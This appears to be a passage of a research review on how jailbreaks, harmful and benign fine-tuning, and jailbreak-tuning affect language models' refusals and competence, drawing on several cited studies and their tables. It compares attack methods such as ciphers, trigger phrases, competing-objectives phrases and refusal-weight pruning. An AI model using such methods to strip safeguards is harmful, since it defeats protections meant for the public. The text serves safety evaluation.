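The fine-tuning attack gives the most relevant result for comparing fine-tuned models. Nikolić and colleagues took models that refused questions on a subject and retrained them on ordinary questions and answers from that subject. The 70-billion-parameter model largely kept its original accuracy in both mathematics and biology. Even when fine-tuning had created the refusals, further fine-tuning removed them without a large loss of accuracy.

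This is good evidence that a model can go from refusing to answering without becoming less competent. If refusal training had erased the knowledge, or if answering forbidden questions always reduced accuracy, accuracy should have fallen here too. The counter-instruction result supports the same conclusion, but more weakly, because the counter-instruction may only have cancelled another instruction, whereas fine-tuning changed the weights and the model kept its ability.

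The fine-tuning in this study was also unusually favourable to accuracy, because the model practised on correct answers from the same subject as the test. If the refusal training had done some damage, this practice could have repaired it. An attacker's harmful examples may contain vague or wrong answers, which the model could learn to imitate. Benign fine-tuning normally includes no practice on the forbidden subject. And because the fine-tuned models in this study received plain questions, their results can't show whether the special wording in jailbreak-tuning itself reduces accuracy.

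The models had also been trained to refuse only recently, and only on narrow topics. A model trained to refuse grade-school mathematics had already seen a great deal of mathematics, and developers had trained it to be good at the subject. Commercial safety training covers many subjects and often happens alongside other training, and developers don't usually try to make their models excel at the tasks they forbid. I therefore take the result as showing that fine-tuning doesn't have to reduce accuracy, not as an estimate of how much it usually does.

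### Newer models under 28 jailbreaks

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested a much larger set of 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five multiple-choice tests of biology and related science. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used a cipher or other encoding, and the rest used methods such as role play or injected instructions. Most of the 28 came from outside experts who had attacked Anthropic's deployed safeguards for rewards or in organised testing, and a minority came from academic papers.

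The researchers didn't train the models to refuse anything. They asked harmless questions with and without each jailbreak and compared the accuracy, much as Souly and colleagues had done with GPT-4o. They also asked each question in ten ways, for example by requesting an explanation first or telling the model to criticise its own answer. For each jailbreak and test they kept the best of the ten scores, and they did the same for the baseline without a jailbreak. The relative loss is

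loss = 1 − (best accuracy with the jailbreak / best accuracy without it).

The table shows each model's average relative loss, calculated from the reported accuracies. In absolute terms, Haiku 4.5 lost 20.4 percentage points on average, and Opus 4.6 lost 7.1 at its maximum thinking effort, which lets it reason at length before answering. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and CloningScenarios of multi-step laboratory problems.

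| Model | Average over five tests | WMDP biology | GPQA Diamond | CloningScenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% | 33.0% | 39.5% | 31.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 24.3% | 13.7% | 26.8% | 29.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 10.0% | 23.7% | 27.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 11.8% | 6.9% | 17.8% | 17.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 11.4% | 5.9% | 17.5% | 17.3% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 7.7% | 2.3% | 5.5% | 24.5% |

Most of the loss in the bottom row comes from CloningScenarios. Without that test, the average loss is about 3.5%. Extra thinking raised Opus 4.6's accuracy on CloningScenarios under jailbreaks from 62.7% to 73.2%, but the baseline rose more, from 75.8% to 97.0%, so the relative loss grew to 24.5%. The baseline accuracies are consistent with a test of just 33 questions, each worth three percentage points. A best-of-ten score on so few questions depends a good deal on luck, so I wouldn't read much into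 the 24.5%.

A relative loss can obscure how much ability a model still has. Under an average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort did better on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did with no jailbreak. Someone seeking dangerous help would presumably prefer a strong model that has lost a few percent of its accuracy to a weaker one at full accuracy.

The averages weight all 28 jailbreaks equally, although most do not get past Anthropic's current safeguards. The risk depends on whether an attack can both work and leave the model competent. The strongest automated attack in the study did both, and Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy under it at maximum thinking effort.

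Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on lost competence to argue that a model is safe to release. Companies have begun to rate jailbreaks partly by the quality of the model's output. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity gives a lower rating for capability gain if an attacker needs expert judgment to pick out the outputs that work. On a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, the top rating for capability gain means that a jailbroken model can carry out cyberattacks about as well as one without safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

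### Reasoning, recall and longer tasks

Jailbreaks generally reduce accuracy more on questions that need reasoning than on those that mainly need memory. To measure how much a test depends on reasoning, Zhu and colleagues compared the model's baseline score when it answered immediately with its baseline score under the best of the ten ways of asking. The difference averaged 1.1 percentage points on WMDP and 24.7 on GPQA Diamond. On average across all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

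Across the five tests, the accuracy losses of Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 rose with this measure of reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for each model. The correlation was only 0.30 for Haiku 4.5 because it did badly on every test, often because it had trouble reading the question. In GPQA Diamond answers from three of the models, decoding the text successfully correlated strongly with answering correctly (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Five tests are very few for a correlation, and these also differ in subject and length, so the researchers' description of the pattern as suggestive seems right.

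They propose that handling a complicated jailbreak uses some of the capacity a model needs for multi-step reasoning, and that small mistakes then build up. They did not test this directly, but it fits their finding that jailbreaks that add more text to a question reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. How unpredictable the added text was made no clear difference. They also cite earlier work in which models could translate a cipher accurately but reasoned poorly when they had to write their reasoning in it.

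Jailbreaks may reduce accuracy more on long tasks than on single questions, because errors can build up over many steps. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave an AI agent 30 open-ended biology research tasks that required it to use tools and hand some of the work to other agents. The model was a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 4.6, which is not supposed to refuse, so a lower score should mostly reflect lost competence. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Across nine jailbreaks, the average relative loss was 40.0%, which implies a score of about 35%. On single questions, the same model lost only 8–15%.

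The loss in performance ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%, depending on the jailbreak. Part of this loss comes from how the researchers adapted the jailbreaks. They told the agent to keep using the cipher throughout the task, and it did so only some of the time. They also acknowledge that a more skilled attacker might find versions that reduce performance less. AgentHarm, an earlier benchmark of harmful agent tasks, found little loss of ability, but Nikolić and colleagues note that this result came from a single jailbreak. The 40% figure is therefore a reason to measure competence on long tasks separately, but it is a poor basis for predicting that competence.

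### Do abler models lose less?

In the Claude results, the average accuracy loss falls with each step from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. But when Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the loss from most attacks was about as high in the larger models as in the smallest. They concluded that the loss is no smaller in more capable models.

The two studies calculate the loss differently, but this does not explain the disagreement, because Zhu and colleagues found smaller losses with a method that tends to make losses look larger. Suppose a model normally gets 90 of 100 questions right, and under a jailbreak it answers 80 and gets 72 of those right. The jailbreak tax counts only the questions the model answered, so accuracy is still 90% and the tax is zero. Zhu and colleagues divide by all the questions, so accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, a relative loss of 20%.

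A better explanation may be that the studies covered models of different ability. The three Llama models differ in size but belong to one generation, and the largest scored 82.8% on the WMDP biology questions without a jailbreak. Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the Claude models, scored 82.2%, so the Claude comparison starts about where the Llama comparison stops. Perhaps the loss of accuracy from a jailbreak stays high up to roughly that level of ability and then falls. WMDP scores are a crude guide to ability, though. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort scored 89.9%, less than eight points above Haiku 4.5, but lost only 2.3% of its accuracy on that test, while Haiku 4.5 lost 33.0%. The test barely measures whatever protects the newer models, which could be skill at following long and confusing instructions. Newer training may improve that skill more than size alone does.

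Extended reasoning accounts for part of the improvement. Raising Opus 4.6 to maximum thinking effort cut its loss on GPQA Diamond from 17.5% to 5.5%, and its average loss from 11.4% to 7.7%. But Opus 4.6 had already reached 11.4% without the extra effort, compared with 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, so most of the difference between those two models has some other cause. (The ordinary setting was not free of reasoning, since most of the ten ways of asking encouraged it.)

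The choice of attacks probably matters more. The largest losses in the Llama study came from attacks that rewrite the prompt. If the rewriting drops or changes a number, a better model cannot recover it, so there is no reason for that part of the loss to shrink as models improve. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and ciphers, which leave the whole question in the prompt for any model able to read it. Nineteen of their 28 jailbreaks involved encoding, and more capable models are better at decoding, so losses from this set of attacks were likely to fall as models improved. Encoding doesn't fully explain the trend, because losses from the jailbreaks without ciphers also fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, and then stayed low.

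Keeping the best of ten scores also favours the stronger models. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort most often scored best when asked to decode the text first, while Haiku 4.5 most often scored best when asked for the answer directly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that weaker models can't make use of the extra structure. Using a single way of asking would have lowered the scores on most jailbreaks by several percentage points, a difference too small to explain the whole trend but one that could make it steeper. Keeping the best score also assumes a somewhat too well-informed attacker. The researchers could pick it because they had the answers, whereas someone with a new question would have to guess from experience which way of asking works best.

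The two studies can't separate these explanations because they have no models and few attacks in common. Running the rewriting attacks on the Claude models, and the ciphers on the three sizes of Llama, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the attacks. I suspect that stronger models lose less accuracy to jailbreaks that are merely hard to read or follow, but that their strength helps much less against jailbreaks that corrupt the question.

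## How well benignly fine-tuned models answer harmful requests

Studies usually find lower harmfulness scores after benign fine-tuning than after harmful fine-tuning. Most papers report only a single score that combines how often the model refuses with the quality of its answers, but a few give enough detail to partly tell whether the lower scores come from more refusals or poorer answers.

### The 2023 scores

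Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and reported the average rating and the share of answers rated 5. Their benign data came mainly from Alpaca, about 52,000 everyday instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model, and Dolly, about 15,000 instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. Before fine-tuning, all the average ratings were between 1.05 and 1.29.

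| Model and fine-tuning data | Average rating | Share rated 5 | Average of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 harmful examples | 4.82 | 91.8% | 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 2.47 | 31.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 2.11 | 23.9% | 1.2 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, 100 harmful examples | 4.54 | 80.0% | 2.7 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 1.79 | 16.1% | 1.2 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 1.61 | 12.1% | 1.1 |

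The last column follows from the other two. If r is the share of answers rated 5 and x is the average of the rest, then

average = 5r + (1 − r)x, so x = (average − 5r) / (1 − r).

For GPT-3.5 Turbo after Alpaca, that is (2.47 − 1.59) / 0.682, or about 1.3.

Most of the benignly fine-tuned models' answers that didn't get the worst rating (1) got the best (5). At most a fifth of the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on Alpaca were rated 2, 3 or 4. Without the answers rated 1, this model's average would be between 3.8 and 4.8, depending on the mix of middle ratings. The average for the model trained on harmful examples would be between 4.8 and 4.9. Excluding the answers rated 1 therefore shrinks the gap between the two models' averages from 2.35 points to about one point at most, and may almost eliminate it.

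This suggests that refusals caused most of the gap, but a rating of 1 doesn't always mean the model refused. GPT-4 was checking for violations of the companies' usage policies, so a willing but useless reply could also get a 1. Similarly, an answer could get a 5 without being correct.

The models' training also differed in ways other than the harmfulness of the data. The harmful examples came with a system prompt that encouraged obedience, and were used for more epochs of training. Benign fine-tuning consistently weakened refusals more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other requests, so the benignly fine-tuned models probably answered a different mix of questions from the attacked ones.

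When Qi and colleagues trained models for longer on Alpaca, the share of answers rated most harmful did not necessarily keep rising. They thought overfitting had probably made the models worse at answering requests, including harmful ones. The harmfulness ratings alone can't confirm that the models lost capability.

Another study found a clearer sign of lost helpfulness. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 to continue passages from books. On requests worded to encourage an answer, its average harmfulness rating rose from 1.07 to 2.88, and the share of answers rated 5 rose from 0.8% to 34.4%. On plain requests, the fine-tuned model got a 5 only 23.3% of the time. It repeated or evaded the question on most of the rest, and Pelrine and colleagues suggest that the book text had weakened its helpfulness as well as its safeguards.

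The answers that didn't get a 5 averaged about 1.8 by the formula above, compared with 1.3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The higher average would fit with more of these answers being weak attempts rather than refusals, although the two experiments used different requests.

The same book text lowered GPT-3.5's average from 4.33 to 3.86. With the encouraging wording, the original GPT-3.5 already gave worst-rated answers to 63.7% of the requests, so fine-tuning had fewer refusals left to remove. The simplest explanation for the fall is that the model became worse at answering questions, though more refusals could also have lowered the average, and the ratings don't distinguish the two. Fine-tuning on a sample of Alpaca raised GPT-3.5's average to 4.75 but barely changed GPT-4's, which ended at 1.13. Alpaca consists of instructions and answers, so it makes sense that training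 on it would damage helpfulness less than training on a novel.

### Counting refusals separately

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, on all of Alpaca or Dolly, or on 100 random examples from one of those datasets. They then gave each fine-tuned model 520 harmful instructions and counted the answers that contained no standard refusal phrase. They also counted the answers that GPT-3.5, instructed to mark down repetitive or overly vague text, gave the top harmfulness rating. Dividing the second count by the first gives a rough measure of answer quality when the model complies.

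| Fine-tuning data | No refusal phrase | Top rating | Top-rated share of non-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.3% | 65.8% | 69% |
| All of Alpaca | 43.6% | 34.6% | 79% |
| All of Dolly | 60.7% | 44.8% | 74% |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 18.7% | 13.0% | 70% |
| 100 random Dolly examples | 14.4% | 8.2% | 57% |

The benignly fine-tuned models refused much more often than the attacked model, but when they answered, their answers were about as likely to get the top rating. Only the model trained on a hundred random Dolly examples did noticeably worse, and its figure comes from about 75 non-refusals per run. These results are evidence against the idea that benign fine-tuning generally produces willing but incompetent models, which would have made the last column much lower in the benign rows than in the harmful one.

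The cautions about refusal phrases, easier requests and judges that miss errors also apply to these ratios. The harmful training examples came from 2022 tests of older language models, and their answers may not have been good to imitate, so an attacker with better training data might get better answers than those behind the 69% figure.

He and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 100 random problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset, and measured its accuracy on other problems from it. Accuracy rose slightly, from 18.4% to 21.0%, while the share of top-rated harmful answers rose from zero to 41.0%. The model therefore lost many of its refusals without losing ability, at least in the subject it was trained on.

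Benign fine-tuning can still reduce a model's general ability, by roughly as much as harmful fine-tuning does. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, tested fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions on harmless subjects and uses a judge model to grade the answers out of ten. The original model scored 5.40. It scored 3.62 after fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples, 3.92 after fine-tuning on all of the benign dataset Alpaca, and 3.36 after fine-tuning on all of Dolly, which is also benign.

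The attacked model was damaged about as much as the benignly fine-tuned models, so general damage is unlikely to explain why the benignly fine-tuned models had lower harmfulness scores. Some of the drop may also reflect shorter answers rather than lost knowledge, since Guan and colleagues found in a separate test that shorter training answers led to lower MT-Bench scores. TamperBench also tests benign fine-tuning, and it allows a closer comparison of harmfulness with retained ability.

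Guan and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on specially selected harmless samples can bring harmfulness scores close to those from fine-tuning on harmful data. The resulting models lose little more on MT-Bench than other fine-tuned models do, but all the fine-tuned models score well below the original on that benchmark.

Raw harmfulness scores are not comparable across these studies. After fine-tuning on the whole of Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 1.79 in the experiments by Qi and colleagues, 2.5 in those by He and colleagues and 1.38 in those by Guan and colleagues. The study by He and colleagues used different requests and a different judge, but the other two used the same 330 requests and their averages still differed by 0.4, about half the increase that Qi and colleagues attributed to the fine-tuning.

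### Dolly and newer models

StrongREJECT should be more useful here than a harmfulness rating, because it measures how specific and convincing an answer is. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, April 2026) reports StrongREJECT scores for three open-weight models that the researchers fine-tuned on Dolly. The models answered requests from five categories, including malware and privacy violations, with no jailbreak. In a separate attack, the researchers pruned the original models by zeroing the weights most responsible for refusals.

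| Model | Original | After Dolly | Refusals pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.026 | 0.300 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.088 | 0.204 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.095 | 0.224 | 0.66 |

Fine-tuning on Dolly clearly weakened the models' safeguards, but their scores afterward are low, and Orgad and colleagues don't report how often these models refused. The low scores could therefore come from refusals, poor answers or both. If the Dolly models answered as well as the pruned ones whenever they did answer, they answered about 43%, 30% and 34% of the requests, respectively. If they answered every request, the average quality of their answers was only 0.2 to 0.3.

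The earlier results suggest that frequent refusals are the more likely explanation. Almost all of Qi and colleagues' ratings were at the two ends of the scale, and the benignly fine-tuned models in He and colleagues' work did about as well as the attacked one when refusals were excluded. However, those results mostly concern a Llama model from 2023, and checking the explanation would require the separate scores for each answer.

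The quality of the answers may also be somewhat lower than their StrongREJECT scores suggest. In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned damaged models on harmful examples and found that StrongREJECT could overrate answers that looked like harmful replies but had little usable content. One nonsensical set of instructions scored 0.73, while a real answer to the same request scored 0.84. The training answers in Dolly don't look like harmful replies, so the problem may be smaller for models fine-tuned on Dolly.

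Orgad and colleagues mainly wanted to find the weights a model needs to write harmful answers. They identified about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights and set them to zero before fine-tuning the models on Dolly. After Dolly, the averages were 0.036 for the Llama model, 0.083 for the smaller Qwen model and 0.153 for the larger one. This fits the idea that benign fine-tuning exposes an ability the model already has, and exposes less when that ability is damaged. But the pruning also made the models more cautious, so some of the reduction could again come from refusals.

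Research on the models' internal states also suggests a change in willingness. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared Llama3-8B before and after benign fine-tuning. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads text, for a hundred harmful and a hundred harmless prompts. They used the difference between the two averages as a direction for the perception of harm. They derived a direction for compliance in the same way, from compliant and refusing replies to harmful requests. They then gave both versions new harmful prompts and measured how far the activations pointed in each direction.

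After fine-tuning, the measure of harm perception had barely changed, while the measure of compliance had risen much more, starting from the middle layers. Harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separate in a simplified map of the activations. The model apparently still detected that a request was harmful but was more likely to comply, which agrees with what Guo and colleagues found about the routing of harmful requests.

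The comparison is loose because the two directions come from different kinds of text. They don't share a natural unit, so a small shift in one could matter as much as a large shift in the other. The result also covers only whether the models comply, not the quality of their answers.

Zhang and colleagues used LlamaGuard 3, Meta's classifier, to label answers safe or unsafe. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples from Dolly, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 59.7% of requests from the same benchmark that Orgad and colleagues used, compared with 7.9% before. Dividing the StrongREJECT average of 0.300 for the same model and dataset by this rate would not give a clear measure of quality per unsafe answer, because the two groups trained their models differently, used different selections of requests and counted different things. Readers could calculate that quality if a single group published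 a refusal rate and a quality score for the same answers.

### Models that answer in one letter

A more serious problem arises when fine-tuning changes the form of a model's answers, which can badly distort a safety test. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council of Canada showed this in June 2026 in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They argue that many earlier studies chose their training settings almost arbitrarily, whereas a business would normally choose the settings that made the model best at its task. They therefore measured task accuracy alongside safety.

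The study fine-tuned four small open-weight models, two from the Llama family and two from the Qwen family, with between one and eight billion parameters. It used five harmless datasets. Alpaca has no standard measure of accuracy, but the other four have answers that a program can check: GSM8K, Science10k (science questions with worked reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice school science questions) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about short passages). The training answers are single letters in ARC and "True" or "False" in BoolQ.

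After each pass through the data, the researchers tested the model on its own task and on 1,840 safety questions drawn from several existing benchmarks. LlamaGuard 3 judged whether the answers to the safety questions were unsafe. To check whether the answers were coherent, the researchers measured their perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to another language model, in this case the older GPT-2. For a text of N tokens,

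perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)).

Ordinary prose has fairly low perplexity because each word is reasonably predictable from those before it, while garbled text usually has high perplexity. Perplexity doesn't measure accuracy, so fluent but wrong instructions would pass this check.

For each model and task, the next table gives the share of unsafe answers from the version with the highest task accuracy.

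| Model | Original | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

Most of the changes are modest, and some models became safer by this measure. The two Qwen models look very different after fine-tuning on ARC, a set of harmless school science questions. Taken at face value, the results mean that this fine-tuning led Qwen-3-4B to give unsafe answers to almost 900 of the 1,840 test questions.

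Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the answers and found that models trained on ARC and BoolQ had learned the answer format too well and were using it on the safety questions, replying to harmful requests with a single letter or word. LlamaGuard labelled many of these replies unsafe. For example, a Llama model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE" to a request for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, and LlamaGuard labelled the reply unsafe.

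An answer like this is useless to a criminal. A search for refusal phrases would also count it as a success for the attacker, whereas it should score zero under StrongREJECT's instructions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that LlamaGuard was misclassifying incapable answers as unsafe. They suspect that its training data included too few exchanges of this kind. LlamaGuard classifies the request and the reply together, so the harmful request may have outweighed the almost empty reply.

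Among all the fine-tuned versions of Qwen-3-4B, the average share of unsafe answers rose with perplexity. Training on very short answers doesn't always produce a high share, though, since only 5.2% of Qwen-3-4B's answers were unsafe after fine-tuning on BoolQ. The Qwen models' results after fine-tuning on ARC and BoolQ varied from version to version, going far outside the range for the other datasets. This variation could come from how the judge handles nearly empty replies as easily as from a change in the model's willingness to answer harmful requests.

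The models' inability to write a useful paragraph did not show up in their accuracy scores. Qwen-3-4B's accuracy on ARC rose from 78.2% to 86.9%, and Qwen-3-8B's rose from 86.4% to 91.0%, so both had improved by the usual standard for fine-tuning. A multiple-choice exam such as MMLU would probably miss the problem too, because it uses the answer format these models had learned. Tests of whether a fine-tuned model has kept its abilities should therefore include some tasks with long answers.

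Guan and colleagues had already seen a similar effect with GPT-4-style judging. When they trained a Llama model on answers of only a few tokens, its harmfulness rating on one category of requests rose sharply, while its MT-Bench score fell. Asked to recommend an addictive medicine, a model trained on one-token answers gave only the name of a drug. A judge can reasonably call that reply harmful because the model complied, but a person could have found the same information in a dictionary. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that such short replies limit the practical harm.

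The same confusion can make a defence look better than it is. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weight changes after fine-tuning to keep them closer to the model's original safety training. For Qwen-3-4B on ARC, it cut the share of unsafe answers from 48.7% to under 6%, while accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. But it also made those answers more coherent, so much of the apparent gain in safety may have come from giving LlamaGuard normal sentences to judge.

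Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity next to safety scores. They also suggest rewriting the safety questions in the format of the fine-tuning task, which would be closer to how people will use the model. Either step would have exposed the one-letter answers, but the study didn't measure whether coherent harmful answers are correct, and these steps wouldn't show that.

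### Other judges and other questions

Alpaca's answers are ordinary text, so models fine-tuned on it are much less likely to give one-letter replies. Even for these models, the conclusion depended on the judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared LlamaGuard, which judges whether an answer is unsafe, with a classifier from the safety benchmark SORRY-Bench, which judges whether an answer complies with the request. The compliance rate was generally higher than the share of unsafe answers, which they take to mean that the models often gave safe answers that weren't refusals.

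That is plausible, but the classifiers also check for different things. LlamaGuard checks for content in a fixed list of hazard categories, while the SORRY-Bench classifier checks for anything that directly helps with the request. An answer could therefore help with an undesirable request that falls outside LlamaGuard's list. If an answer is weak, one classifier might also count the attempt while the other detects nothing dangerous. The two rates alone don't show how often each of these happened.

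The classifiers agreed more closely on the larger models. For the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, they could even disagree about the direction of change. As training on Alpaca continued, the share of unsafe answers fell while the compliance rate rose overall. A model that was increasingly likely to comply but not very capable might produce this pattern. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest that smaller models write less coherent answers, which would make both classifiers less reliable.

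Whether fine-tuning made a model safer also depended on the questions. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gave a much smaller share of unsafe answers than before on SORRY-Bench, but a larger share on 500 questions from another benchmark, BeaverTails. The researchers had used GPT-4o to pick those 500 for clearly harmful intent, and they agreed with 78% of the 100 GPT-4o classifications they checked by hand. An average over all 1,840 questions hides this difference.

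The length of training can also change the result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the share of unsafe answers generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell. By the end, both eight-billion-parameter models were on average about as safe as when they started, and usually at their most accurate. The researchers don't know why the safeguards seemed to recover. Qi and colleagues used a single pass in their main benign experiments in 2023, so they may have tested the models near their least safe point.

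The type of fine-tuning data may explain an even larger difference. Zhang and colleagues also used LlamaGuard 3 to judge answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but they fine-tuned the model on general instructions. It gave unsafe answers to 34.5% of requests after training on Alpaca and 59.7% after training on Dolly. In the Canadian study, which fine-tuned the same model on narrower tasks with checkable answers, the figures were between 3.6% and 7.8%. The studies used different requests and training settings, so the type of data can't explain the whole difference. Still, the range is too wide for a single number to describe how benign fine-tuning affects a model's willingness to answer harmful requests. A model's score on the task it was fine-tuned for is also a poor guide to the quality of the harmful answers it does give.

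## Jailbreak-tuning compared with plain harmful fine-tuning

Benign and harmful training data differ in subject, length and style as well as in harmfulness, so it is hard to tell which difference changed the answers. Jailbreak-tuning and plain harmful fine-tuning are easier to compare, because researchers can use the same harmful examples for both and add a phrase or trigger to only one set. Murphy and colleagues did this in 2025 with seven models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune at the time. The additions often raised the harmfulness scores greatly, and readers can use the refusal rates in the paper's appendices to estimate roughly how much of the rise came from better answers.

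### The same examples with and without an addition

The seven models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. All are well behind the best models of late 2026. The researchers fine-tuned each model on harmful requests paired with detailed answers, mixed with a larger amount of harmless text. They then gave it 60 requests from StrongREJECT, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers.

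Some of the additions for jailbreak-tuning were triggers, text unrelated to the request. Some were style instructions, which are harmless in themselves and would not work as jailbreak prompts. Others asked for the answer in a cipher or in a low-resource language, one with little training text. The rest, which Murphy and colleagues call competing objectives, brought the model's training to be helpful into conflict with its training to refuse. The researchers tried three versions of each kind, except ciphers and languages, for which they tried six.

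The same team first reported the method in *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), where they explained that they also adjusted the training answers to fit the addition. If the request asks for a cipher, for example, the training answer has to be in that cipher. Part of any difference in the results could therefore come from the changed answers. The comparison covers only six models, because the provider's moderation blocked the plain harmful fine-tuning runs for Claude 3 Haiku.

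### What the addition did to the scores

GPT-4o averaged about 0.35 on StrongREJECT after plain harmful fine-tuning. Adding only a style instruction to the same examples raised the average to 0.7 or more. Competing-objectives additions scored highest on nearly every model, typically 0.8 or more. Murphy and colleagues were 95% confident that competing-objectives additions were the most effective of the ten methods they compared on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, they could conclude only that this method was among the top three.

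Jailbreak prompts without fine-tuning were much less effective. Six strong prompts from the research literature scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. The researchers tried each prompt only once per request, which slightly disadvantaged two of the six because their inventors recommend repeated attempts.

In a smaller experiment on GPT-4 that tested all four combinations of training and asking with or without a competing-objectives phrase, scores were highest when the phrase was in both the training data and the test requests. Adding it only to the test requests raised the scores of a plainly fine-tuned model somewhat. Training with the phrase had little effect when the requests lacked it. Harmful training examples were also necessary. On a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned only on harmless text, the phrase lowered the refusal rate by just two percentage points.

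A jailbreak-tuned model can look almost as safe as the original to anyone who doesn't know the phrase. A tester who leaves the phrase out will mostly get refusals, and could wrongly conclude that the attack had failed or that the model couldn't give useful answers.

The advantage depends heavily on the amount of training. Murphy and colleagues varied the amount of harmful data and the strength and length of training on two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Harmless text alone had limited effects that varied little across settings. With harmful data added, all the attacks had little effect at the lightest settings and reached similar maximum scores at the heaviest. In between, the models with competing-objectives phrases became harmful first. Triggers were not consistently better than plain harmful fine-tuning on either model.

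When the researchers removed the harmless text, leaving only harmful examples, the scores of the jailbreak-tuned Gemini models rose. Gemini 1.5 Flash gained around 50 percentage points, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose scores were already high, gained only 10 to 20.

This suggests that an added phrase makes harmful fine-tuning more efficient, but perhaps does not greatly raise the limit of what it can achieve. The 0.35 for GPT-4o came from plain fine-tuning on one modest set of harmful examples, and more examples might have taken it much higher. When Hossain and colleagues later searched for the best settings for each attack on open-weight models, the competing-objectives method averaged 0.84 and plain harmful fine-tuning 0.82.

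### How much of the gain is willingness

GPT-4 is the only model for which Murphy and colleagues tabulate both the refusal rate and the average score. They report both at three points during training, using the smallest amount of harmful data they tried on GPT-4. The table below averages the three points. Its last column divides the average score by the share of requests answered, which gives the quality of the answers when the model complies.

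| Training data for GPT-4 | Requests answered | Average score | Quality given compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples alone | 9% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| With a trigger | 31% | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| With a style instruction | 68% | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| With a competing-objectives phrase | 53% | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| With a cipher | 53% | 0.23 | 0.44 |

Most of the variation is in the first column. The competing-objectives phrase multiplied the share of requests answered by almost six, but the quality of the answers by only 1.5. The increase in quality alone would have raised the average score from 0.05 to just 0.07, while the increase in the share answered alone would have raised it to about 0.27.

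Even the modest rise in quality is doubtful, because the figure of 0.50 for plain harmful fine-tuning is based on very few answers. GPT-4 answered only about three to seven requests at each of the three points, probably including some of the same ones each time. The trigger, the style instruction and the competing-objectives phrase all gave a quality of about 0.75, although the share of requests answered ranged from 31% to 68%. These additions seem to have changed how often GPT-4 answered, with little effect on the quality of its answers.

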